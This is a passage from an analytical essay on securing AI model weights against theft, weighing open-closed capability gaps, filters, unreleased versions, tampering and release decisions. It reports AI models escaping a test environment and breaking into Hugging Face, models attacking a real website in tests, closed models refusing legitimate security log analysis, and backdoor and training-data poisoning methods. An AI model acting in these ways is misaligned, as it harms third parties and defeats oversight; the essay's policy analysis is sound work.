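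The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day of its release and 93 days behind by 3 December, because Raschka's later figure includes the time since release. An average over every day, like Epoch's, therefore tends to be higher than a figure for release day. This may partly explain why the lag in cyber ability seemed to grow in the autumn. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's scores from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result as a comparison with closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from October, the lag was closer to five months when GLM-5.3 came out.

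A lag in months also doesn't show how much more capable the stolen model would be. Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, scored 166 on Epoch's index. About ten weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The eight-point increase was as large as the average gap between open and closed models in the spring. OpenAI had taken more than eight months to gain as much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When closed models improve this quickly, even a two-month lead can mean a large difference in capability.

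The open alternative has also become more useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made closed models profitable. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. The lag shrank only modestly, but a thief in 2026 had a much better free alternative than one in early 2025.

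All these measures leave out models that outsiders can't test. Epoch gives this as another reason its estimate may be too low, since leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who breaks into a developer's network can take a model that hasn't been launched. The thief's lead is then the open-closed gap plus the time between finishing the model and launching it. OpenAI was already restricting work on Astra in August 2026 and launched it in September, so a thief who took it in August would have gained at least a few extra weeks. If a company never launches a model, the extra time could be much longer.

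### When the thief's advantage ends

A thief has exclusive use of a stolen ability only until somebody publishes weights with the same ability. It makes no difference to the thief who publishes them. So the length of exclusive use is

(the earlier of the developer's own release and anyone else's equal release) − (the date of the theft).

A thief gains no exclusive use of a stolen model if the public already has an equally capable one. If someone else has already published an equal model, a later release by the developer doesn't reduce the thief's advantage any further. The developer's release therefore weakens the case for security only if it comes first, and only by as much as it shortens the thief's exclusive use. Without that release, the exclusive use would have lasted until someone else published an equal model.

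OpenAI's gpt-oss probably gave the public little general ability that it didn't already have. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open model released 11 days earlier, scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so the order isn't certain. Gpt-oss may have added more ability at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, where a version that OpenAI retrained had a clear lead over Chinese open models.

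gpt-oss was too weak to affect the value of stealing GPT-5, which scored 150. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese open model, passed that score in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's launch. Given the margin of error, an open model may have matched GPT-5 sooner. Either way, a Chinese company's release, not OpenAI's, made GPT-5's level of general ability openly available.

Muse Spark Open also came after comparable open-weight models from other developers. The Chinese company Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, a few days before Meta launched the closed version 1.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.AI would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A thief who took version 1.2 on launch day would therefore have had at most a few weeks before the public got a comparable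 or better model for cyberattacks, and probably no advantage in biology, where Kimi K3 was about as good. Little of the thief's advantage was left by the time Meta published its own weights.

A release can also shorten the useful life of another company's stolen model. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. A thief who had stolen a comparable closed model from a competitor would have lost exclusive use of it after about ten weeks. Meta had no stronger model to guard, so the release weakened its competitors' case for security more than its own.

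The rule is less exact than it looks, because a developer's release may also speed up other developers' releases. Competitors can study the published weights, build on them or train their own models on the outputs. If a release lets another company publish a stronger model a month sooner, it shortens exclusive use of that stronger ability by a month. None of the available measures separates this effect from progress that competitors would have made anyway.

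The rule also fits criminals better than states. A criminal group usually can't build a frontier model, so its advantage lasts until somebody publishes one. A rival state may have companies close to building an equal model, in which case the theft puts it ahead only until they finish, whether or not they publish the weights. But if the state uses the stolen model to speed up its own research, some of the benefit may continue after the model is out of date.

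### What a shorter lead does to the value of security

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that better security cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and that a thief with exclusive use of the model causes $500 million of harm a month. The theft would happen on launch day, and another company will publish an equal model four months later. Security is then worth

10% × $500 million × 4 months = $200 million.

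If the developer publishes an equally capable model of its own after two months, the thief has only two months of exclusive use, and the value of security falls to $100 million. A $150 million security programme that would be worth buying without that release is then no longer worth its cost.

| Developer's own equal release | Someone else's equal release | Thief's exclusive use | Value of security |
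|---|---|---|---|
| Never | After 4 months | 4 months | $200 million |
| After 2 months | After 4 months | 2 months | $100 million |
| After 6 months | After 4 months | 4 months | $200 million |
| After 2 months | After 1 month | 1 month | $50 million |

In the last two rows, cancelling the developer's own release would not change the value of security, because someone else's release has already set the limit.

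The developer's release after two months lowers the value of security, but it doesn't make the public safer. The harm in months three and four can still happen, and many more people can try to cause it because they no longer need to steal anything. Whether the release is a good idea is a separate calculation, which has to include that harm and the benefits of publishing.

The example also leaves out the fact that a building or network designed to keep weights safe can protect later models. If the developer launches three models a year and each has two months of exclusive value, the same $150 million programme is worth $300 million over the year.

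### When even a short lead matters

The example assumes harm builds up steadily while the thief is ahead. Some harms may instead begin only when a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to plan and carry out a whole attack without expert help. Suppose models below the threshold add no harm, and the first model above it allows $2 billion of harm a month. A thief would then gain nothing from a model just below the threshold, however far ahead of the open models it was, but stealing one just above it two weeks before an equally capable open release would cause $1 billion of harm. Cutting the chance of that theft by 10 percentage points would be worth $100 million, as much as the same cut would be worth for a theft that gave two months of exclusive use under steady harm.

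An open release does not reduce a thief's advantage if harm depends on crossing a capability threshold and only the developer's guarded model has crossed it, as the developers' safety frameworks assume. This holds even if the open model scores almost as well as the guarded one on general benchmarks.

Cyberattacks provide some evidence for both patterns. Two findings suggest a threshold. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which made the model, but AISI also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

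The results for GLM-5.3 look more gradual. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 completed some attacks but not others, so cyberattacks in general may have many small thresholds that together look much like a steady increase.

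Security is worth more when it prevents repeated theft than when it prevents a single theft. An intruder who stays inside a developer's network can take each new model as it appears. Each stolen model loses its advantage after a few months, but by then the intruder has the next one. In the invented example, an intruder who stays for a year has exclusive use of at least one model throughout, so preventing the intrusion is worth $600 million, three times as much as preventing a single theft.

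The developer's own releases do less to reduce that figure. If the developer publishes each model two months after launch, the intruder still has a newer one, so the releases shrink the intruder's lead without ending it. If the harm each month is proportional to the lead, halving the lead would halve the value of security, to $300 million. But if the harm depends on a threshold that only the newest models have crossed, publishing the older ones might not reduce the harm at all.

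A developer worried about this has to find intruders as well as keep them out. If it removes an intruder after four months, the last model stolen may keep its advantage for another four, so the intruder could get eight months of exclusive use in total.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Weight security delays attackers, but the delay protects people only if somebody uses it. AISI calls the open-closed gap "a preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had a comparable model. They regard GLM-5.3 as the end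 of that head start. If Z.AI published the weights at the end of August as planned, the head start lasted between four and five months.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that restricted access works, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it, but Mozilla did fix many flaws in its Firefox browser. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that a single release in April included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported 423 security fixes for that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to much better techniques for directing models and filtering their output, as well as to the new model.

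Even this effort did not make Firefox safe from the open model that followed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to attack all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model worked from fixes that users had not yet received. It had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate flaw that was not yet public, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it.

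These attacks suggest that a head start is more useful for clearing a backlog of old flaws than for protecting against new ones. Each published fix gives attackers a clue that stays useful until users receive the update. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which Ament and colleagues think may be too slow. But similar attacks on Chrome failed even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing, so a well-defended program may still resist the best open model available at the time, though stronger open models may do better.

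Many users are slow to install updates, which is partly why Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it. A fix made in the first week of a four-month head start may not protect these users until near the end. Losing the last two months could deprive them of more than half of the benefit.

A head start of a few months was not enough for the internet as a whole. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of critical flaws that became public in October, about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The people who respond to such emergencies were under strain, and he expected the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, who points out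 that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A longer head start would presumably have helped organisations like hospitals most, since they had done the least to prepare when the actual one ended.

Attackers can be slow as well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that many of the AI-made attacks researchers had found in real use were still poor, because most criminals lacked the skill to use the models well. The delay before ordinary criminals can use a new capability well may therefore be longer than the gap between closed and open models. That is less reassuring about theft, because anyone able to steal well-guarded weights is probably skilled enough to use them.

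Uren (2026) argues that the debate over restricting Mythos is moot because advances in open-weight models mean governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. He thinks organisations should concentrate on strengthening their systems. He is probably right that no company can withhold an ability for long when others are a few months behind. But organisations need time to strengthen their systems, and the Firefox team made more than a year's worth of fixes in a month because it had the model before most attackers did.

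How much of this time defenders would lose depends on what the thief does with the weights. If a criminal group posts them online, every attacker can get them and the head start ends. If a state keeps them secret, it gains an early chance to attack systems that defenders haven't yet repaired, but other attackers still have to wait, and defenders can keep fixing flaws in the meantime.

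## What besides capability does weight security protect?

If a public model were nearly as capable as the one a developer guards, a thief would gain little general ability from the guarded model, but the theft could still do other damage. A developer's open releases give away some of the other things that weight security protects, but the rest would still be at risk from theft.

### Filters that stay behind

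Stolen weights come without the filters that developers run around them, and two Anthropic releases show how much those filters can matter. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking filters.

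The filters seem to work well. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though the tests didn't include attempts to evade the filters. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the filters. They found none, although AISI made some progress towards one. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't need a jailbreak, because they could run the model without the filters.

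A closed model's filters make it easy to underestimate what a thief would gain. Someone who tested Fable 5 on hacking might conclude that many open models were better, even though Anthropic described the unfiltered version as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. Judging whether a closed model is worth guarding requires comparing open models with its unfiltered version.

Publishing a different, weaker model leaves Fable 5's filters in place. But losing those filters matters only if they block something that isn't already public. If an open model could carry out the same attacks once somebody had removed its refusals, a thief would gain nothing by escaping the filters. The argument for protecting them is stronger when the two models are close in general ability but far apart in a dangerous field.

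A developer also can't correct its mistakes in a stolen copy of a model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it, but the suspension would not have stopped anyone from running a stolen copy.

### Versions without safety training

Developers also keep versions of their models that comply with harmful requests more readily than any they sell. Examples are the helpful-only Muse Spark that Meta tested and the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for biology and hacking. OpenAI published weights only for the ordinary gpt-oss.

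A developer that publishes a model may still have unreleased versions of it to protect. A skilled thief would gain little from a helpful-only version, because a modest amount of training can remove the refusals from an ordinary one, but an unskilled thief would gain more from a model that doesn't need that step. A version with specialised training could be useful to both, because they wouldn't have to do that training themselves.

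But model versions without safeguards can cause trouble even if nobody steals their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests that Anthropic ran without the usual hacking safeguards. A configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package.

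In another lapse, which involved far more people, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

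To prevent the contractor lapse, Anthropic needed to know which of its systems ran without safeguards and who could use them. An isolated network for the weights would not have prevented it. Internal versions are therefore a good reason for careful record-keeping and access control, but a weaker one for the most expensive kinds of weight security.

### Training methods and design details

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights also exposes some of the innovations used to make the model. A thief can use these innovations to improve every model they train afterwards, even though the stolen model itself soon goes out of date.

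Research on language models from 2012 to 2023 found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. A laboratory whose methods were eight months behind could therefore, in principle, steal the newer ones and train an equally good model with half the computing power. It would still need its own chips, data and engineers, so trade secrets matter most if the thief is a rival state or a competitor, and hardly at all if it is a criminal gang.

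Some open releases reveal more of these secrets than others. If Patel is right that OpenAI built gpt-oss from publicly known components, competitors learned little from its design. Meta probably revealed more, because Muse Spark Open shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, a closed model that Meta still sells. Competitors can study that base model, but they would presumably find it harder to work out the training data or the later training that distinguishes version 1.3.

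Weight security protects only some of these secrets. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. So a developer could spend heavily on guarding its weights and still lose its best ideas through a former employee.

### Tampering with the weights

An intruder who can reach the weights may be able to alter them as well as copy them. RAND's study covers only theft, not tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes the model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. An attacker could subvert a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a certain trigger.

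Their main scenario is set in 2028, when a few AI coding agents write most new American code. Chinese intelligence officers break into a developer's network, study how it filters training data, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filter. The developer's next agent then adds subtle flaws to software, but only when it recognises an American customer.

Parts of this are already possible. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. Users could exploit that text to get around the model's safeguards. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds that researchers can train open-weight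 models to favour a particular person or organisation in ways that behavioural tests miss.

Tampering harms users of both open and closed models, so publishing the weights does not remove the need to protect them. RAND's point that securing copies of a public model has no value is true of secrecy but not of integrity. If someone tampered with a Gemma model before Google released it, everyone who downloaded it would get the altered version. The one advantage of an open model here is that outsiders can examine its weights for signs of tampering.

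The simplest defence is a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if any of the weights change. The developer signs the checksum digitally, and anyone with a copy of the weights can check that it matches. This costs very little. It can reveal that an attacker has swapped the real weights for a poisoned set, the kind of direct attack that most worries Banerjee and Aarne. It can also protect users from altered copies posted online.

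A checksum doesn't help if the model was already compromised when the developer signed it. Finding poisoned training data requires auditing the data and the finished model, and the methods for both are immature. Limiting outgoing bandwidth makes weights hard to steal but doesn't keep poisoned data out of training. The risk of tampering therefore justifies strict limits on who can change the weights or the training data, but not every measure a developer would take against theft.

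Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and that criminals have little to gain. They also doubt that market incentives alone will be enough to get the necessary research funded. Customers can't easily reward a developer for preventing backdoors they have no way to detect.

### The choice of whether and when to release

A developer that still controls its weights can decide who gets a model and when. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model only to selected defenders. Two months later, it judged its new classifiers strong enough to release a similar model to everyone. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

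The developer would lose all of these options if a thief posted the weights online. If a state stole them and kept its copy secret, the developer could still warn defenders and plan a release, but the planned schedule might no longer make sense.

Publishing a weaker model doesn't affect this choice for the stronger one. The harder case is a developer that publishes every model within a few months, because it seems to have little choice left to protect. How much it has depends on whether the developer would publish whatever it found. Suppose, with invented figures, that it releases 19 models out of 20 and that testing reveals a serious danger in the other one. Publication of that model's weights would cause $10 billion of harm. If security cuts the chance that a thief posts a model's weights before the decision by 10 percentage points, its value for each model is

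10% × 5% × $10 billion = $50 million.

The developer doesn't know in advance which of the 20 models will be the dangerous one, so it has to guard them all. But if it would publish the dangerous model anyway, preserving the choice not to publish has no value. The objection therefore holds for a developer that has committed itself to publishing, but not for one that usually publishes and would stop for a good reason.

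Meta seems closer to the second kind, since it has kept the weights of the original Muse Spark and of Muse Wonder private. That is only weak evidence that it would cancel a release for safety reasons, because it also had commercial reasons to keep them private.

Even a developer that is certain to publish its weights gains something from controlling the timing, because it can use the time before release to add safety training, as Meta did with version 1.2.

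### What the weights are worth to the company

Customers pay a premium for the best models. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That is twice the price of Anthropic's previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. *Anthropic* (2026), by the research firm PitchBook, put the annual recurring revenue of one product, the coding tool Claude Code, at $2.5 billion.

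The premium doesn't last long. Anthropic charged more than twice as much for Mythos Preview in April as it did for Mythos 5 in June, although it expected users to find the newer model at least comparable in most cases. Axios also reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. This is an investment analyst's rule of thumb, but it gives a rough idea of what each open release cost its developer. After *t* months, the fraction of the lead that remains is

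2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life. Gemma 4 came out about a year after the Gemini model it roughly matched, by which time between 25% and 50% of that model's lead would have been left. Muse Spark 1.2 would still have had 77% to 88% of any lead after ten weeks. In practice, Meta gave up less than that, because Kimi K3 had already taken away most of what it could have charged extra for.

A developer can use a licence to keep some of the revenue from an open model. Lambert says that other open developers, like Meta, require large companies to get a separate licence, so they can claim a share when those companies sell access to the model. Meta's terms also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it. No court has tested the licence, but it gives Meta some claim on honest companies, whereas a thief would pay nothing.

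A thief might also struggle to sell a stolen model. PitchBook argues that large companies stay loyal because of support and integration with their own systems, which open-weight models don't replace. A stolen model would lack these too, and few established companies would knowingly build on it. It may therefore be worth much less to a thief than it earns the developer.

### Which measures each aim can justify

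A company's potential losses from theft would justify paying for good security but probably not for the most extreme kind. If a theft cost Anthropic a tenth of Claude Code's annual revenue, or $250 million, cutting the chance of that theft by 10 percentage points would be worth $25 million to the company. That could buy a lot of monitoring and access control, but it probably wouldn't cover shielded buildings and weeks of delayed training.

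RAND's classification groups industrial spies with crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, the attackers that SL3 should stop. A company worried about its competitors therefore has a reason to reach SL3. It has much less reason to go further, unless it expects a state to steal weights for that state's companies. Most of the benefit of SL4 and SL5 would go to people outside the company, so only public safety or the country's lead in AI can justify their full cost.

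Few security measures serve only a commercial aim, because the same measures keep out every kind of thief. Whether the aim is commercial depends mainly on what the developer is protecting. OpenAI's continued protection of o3-mini looks purely commercial, since gpt-oss-20b offers the public about the same ability. Hiding a technique that only makes a model cheaper to run is also mostly commercial.

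The cost of each protection depends largely on whether the attacker is a state.

| What is at stake | What fairly cheap measures can do | What needs SL4 or SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Keep ordinary criminals away from the weights | Stopping a state from running the model unfiltered |
| Versions without safety training | Record every version, restrict and log its use | Stopping a state from stealing one |
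| Training methods | Limit who sees each document, train staff, manage departures | Separate research compartments, shielded rooms, travel restrictions |
| Integrity | Sign the weights and check them regularly | Stopping state agents inside the company |
| The choice to release | Stop criminals who would post the weights | Stopping a state that would use them secretly |
| Revenue | Stop competitors and dishonest employees | Little that revenue alone would justify |

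The cheap measures vary in cost. On the parallel five-level scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use for protecting methods, the third level already requires formal compartments and closer staff screening, much like those at a defence contractor.

RAND advises developers to get one security level working properly before they pay for the next, except that a company expecting to need high security within a few years should start early on the slowest parts. A developer can therefore reduce several of these risks by signing its weights and listing its unfiltered versions, long before it can build an isolated network.

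## What do critics say the releases reveal?

Some critics want developers to publish more and guard less, while others object to publishing models so close to the frontier. Still others accept both publishing and guarding, but think developers are too quick to warn that a model is dangerous, then publish the same sort of model within a year.

These critics often mix two charges that need different evidence. One is that the company is hypocritical, claiming to guard its weights for everyone's safety when its real motive is to protect its revenue. The other is that the security argument is false because a thief couldn't do much harm with the weights. Either charge can be true without the other, since a company that cares only about money may still hold a model that would help terrorists, and a sincere company may overestimate the harm its model could do.

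Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, made separate charges of hypocrisy and error against Zuckerberg in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He called Zuckerberg a hypocrite for celebrating democracy while Meta arranged a vast data centre in Louisiana under non-disclosure agreements, with no public meeting before officials announced the deal. He also argued that Zuckerberg was wrong about AI because he treated safety as a question of who holds power and neglected whether anyone can control the systems. The two charges require different facts, since Meta's secrecy in Louisiana is not evidence that AI is hard to control.

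### Is guarding weights futile or self-serving?

The best-known argument that weight security is futile comes from Zuckerberg's letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that rivals who are good at espionage would steal closed models anyway. If so, closing the weights keeps them from honest users but not from hostile governments, and publishing them does little extra harm.

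He had a point about the strongest attackers, since RAND judged that same year that no company could yet withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. But that doesn't mean guarding weights is pointless. A state that steals weights may keep them secret, whereas published weights are available to everyone, including criminals whom ordinary security would have stopped. And if the weights matter, poor security is a reason for developers to improve it.

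The letter was consistent with Meta's practice in 2024, when the company had no stronger model to guard. It is less consistent now that Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed and watches its weights for theft. Meta could reasonably reply that it is guarding against criminals and competitors, which it can hope to keep out, and not against states, but it would then be conceding that guarding weights has a purpose.

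Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. He said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to publish models (Fortune, 2025). He stated this exception well before Meta used it, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. But he didn't say what sort of change he meant, so almost any later decision would be compatible with his statement.

By August 2026 his argument had moved from espionage to the balance of power. In the essay *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He made the same argument about cybersecurity, where a single holder could break into almost anything but universal access would help everyone fix their systems. He thought the "most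 dangerous scenario" would be leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

Yet Zuckerberg promised to publish only "some" models. This fits the rest of the essay because he mostly means access to a service when he calls for wide distribution. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and let others bid for more computing power. A closed model that anyone can use satisfies that, and Meta's practice is consistent with it. The essay's target would be a company like Anthropic, which in August had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos.

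Access to a service gives people much less power than having the weights. Meta could change the model, raise the price or close an account, so a balance of power built on its service would last only as long as Meta wanted. Zuckerberg's answer is to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. This does limit him, though he acknowledges that he still controls the company.

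The essay also implicitly supports weight security. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and supports export controls to slow foreign competitors. He wants the government to receive partly trained versions of new models so it can repair critical systems before anyone else has the same abilities. He expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. Theft of the newest weights would undo much of this. Giving copies to the government would also create another place from which they could be stolen.

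He also proposes a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people do with their AI agents. That proposal makes closed weights harder to justify on safety grounds, because in April Meta counted monitoring of users' behaviour among the safeguards that made Muse Spark acceptable as a closed model. Filters might still run in a private mode, but Meta would lose some of the oversight that distinguishes a closed model from a published one.

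Meta's AI chief, Wang, has since given a more direct justification, saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson contrasted this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on another podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two statements are compatible if "secret" means unavailable to the public, but Wang's explanation is too brief to show what the security concern is.

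### What the July letter leaves unexplained

The broadest statement in favour of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its signatories wanted to dissuade the American government from restricting open models after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the frontier. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that Microsoft led the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. Meta and Nvidia were among the first. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic didn't sign the letter.

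The signatories argue that open models let small organisations build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, create competition, and make customers less dependent on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models. They add that closed models aren't inherently safe, since intruders can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail.

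They don't explain in the letter why they still withhold some weights, and they don't ask anyone to publish everything. They would reserve frontier-scale capability for problems that need it, and they want legal remedies against people who unlawfully extract value from closed models. Nvidia was more explicit when it launched a related alliance a few days later, writing that the world needs "both closed and open models".

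Google and OpenAI can sign the letter without contradicting themselves, because opposing a ban on open models doesn't commit a company to publishing its own. But the signatories also warn that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in few hands, which is awkward for Google and OpenAI because they run some of those models. They could answer that for the most capable models, the danger of misuse outweighs the danger of concentration. The letter doesn't include that argument, or any way to decide which models it would cover.

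The signatories' best practical evidence is an incident that same month, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. This is a good reason to want capable open models, but a weaker reason to publish the very best ones, since the open models already available were good enough for the job. Developers could also have prevented these refusals by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less.

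Several writers questioned the signatories' motives. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models themselves, and that companies like Replit build products on other people's models and want those models to be cheap. She thought OpenAI might fear a government that decides which models companies may offer. OpenAI's Brockman told journalists that "we really believe in access".

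But Anthropic has interests too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only one of the three still defending a closed business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and was hiding its complexities. He is right that this makes the debate less useful, because when every participant profits from its position, their motives can't be used to judge which position is correct.

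The argument that security is futile fails because security can keep weights from many attackers even if it can't stop every state. The charge of self-interest is partly true of all these companies, but the case for security can still be sound. Critics still have a good argument for keeping capable open models available, including some stronger than those OpenAI and Google now publish. That argument doesn't apply to a developer's best model when only that model has a dangerous ability.

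### Are the releases themselves the mistake?

The opposite criticism assumes that the security argument is true. If criminals could do great harm with a powerful model, a company that publishes one nearly as powerful is giving away what its security is meant to protect. TIME reported in 2024 that many people in AI safety criticised Meta's Llama releases on such grounds. They blamed open models for harms such as deepfakes and feared much worse from stronger ones.

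Amodei comes closest to this view among the heads of the leading companies, but in a reply to the July letter, published on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would miss the point, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

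Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army and security services. He would rather restrict the sale of advanced chips and stop large-scale copying of American models through their outputs.

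His second fear is of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that act against their users' wishes. Open weights matter more here because developers have little control over how people use an open model. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from universities and startups.

Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access favours defenders. He gives an example from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is the strongest argument against the optimism in Zuckerberg's essay. A software company can send users a fix within days of finding a flaw, and the AI that finds the flaw may help to write the fix. But a vaccine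 also needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and a better model can't supply these by itself.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the accusation that Anthropic wants to protect its closed models from competition. A fairer concern is that his proposal could prevent the releases that matter most here, even though he accurately denies seeking a general ban. If developers can't make safeguards that survive retraining, a strict test for dangerous abilities could stop every open release near the frontier. Amodei hopes this won't happen, and he points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

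It would probably have allowed gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested in its worst-case form. Muse Spark Open is harder to judge while Meta's full evaluation is missing. Amodei also says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and would need China's agreement. Without that agreement, American companies might withhold models while Chinese companies went on publishing better ones.

Safety researchers have made a similar case for thresholds. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that each new open model will be an "uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards and standards improve substantially. They note that people produced hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. They also object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against other available models, a baseline that changes as new models are released. They add that DeepSeek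 and Alibaba soon published similar models without comparable tests.

Özcan and colleagues are right that OpenAI judged its release against a moving target, though it also applied its own fixed threshold. Their complaint that OpenAI acted without external oversight is only partly fair, because outside reviewers had examined its method, although they couldn't stop the release. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for stronger models rather than a ban, perhaps with access only for verified users in the riskiest fields. They also propose better defences elsewhere, such as closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

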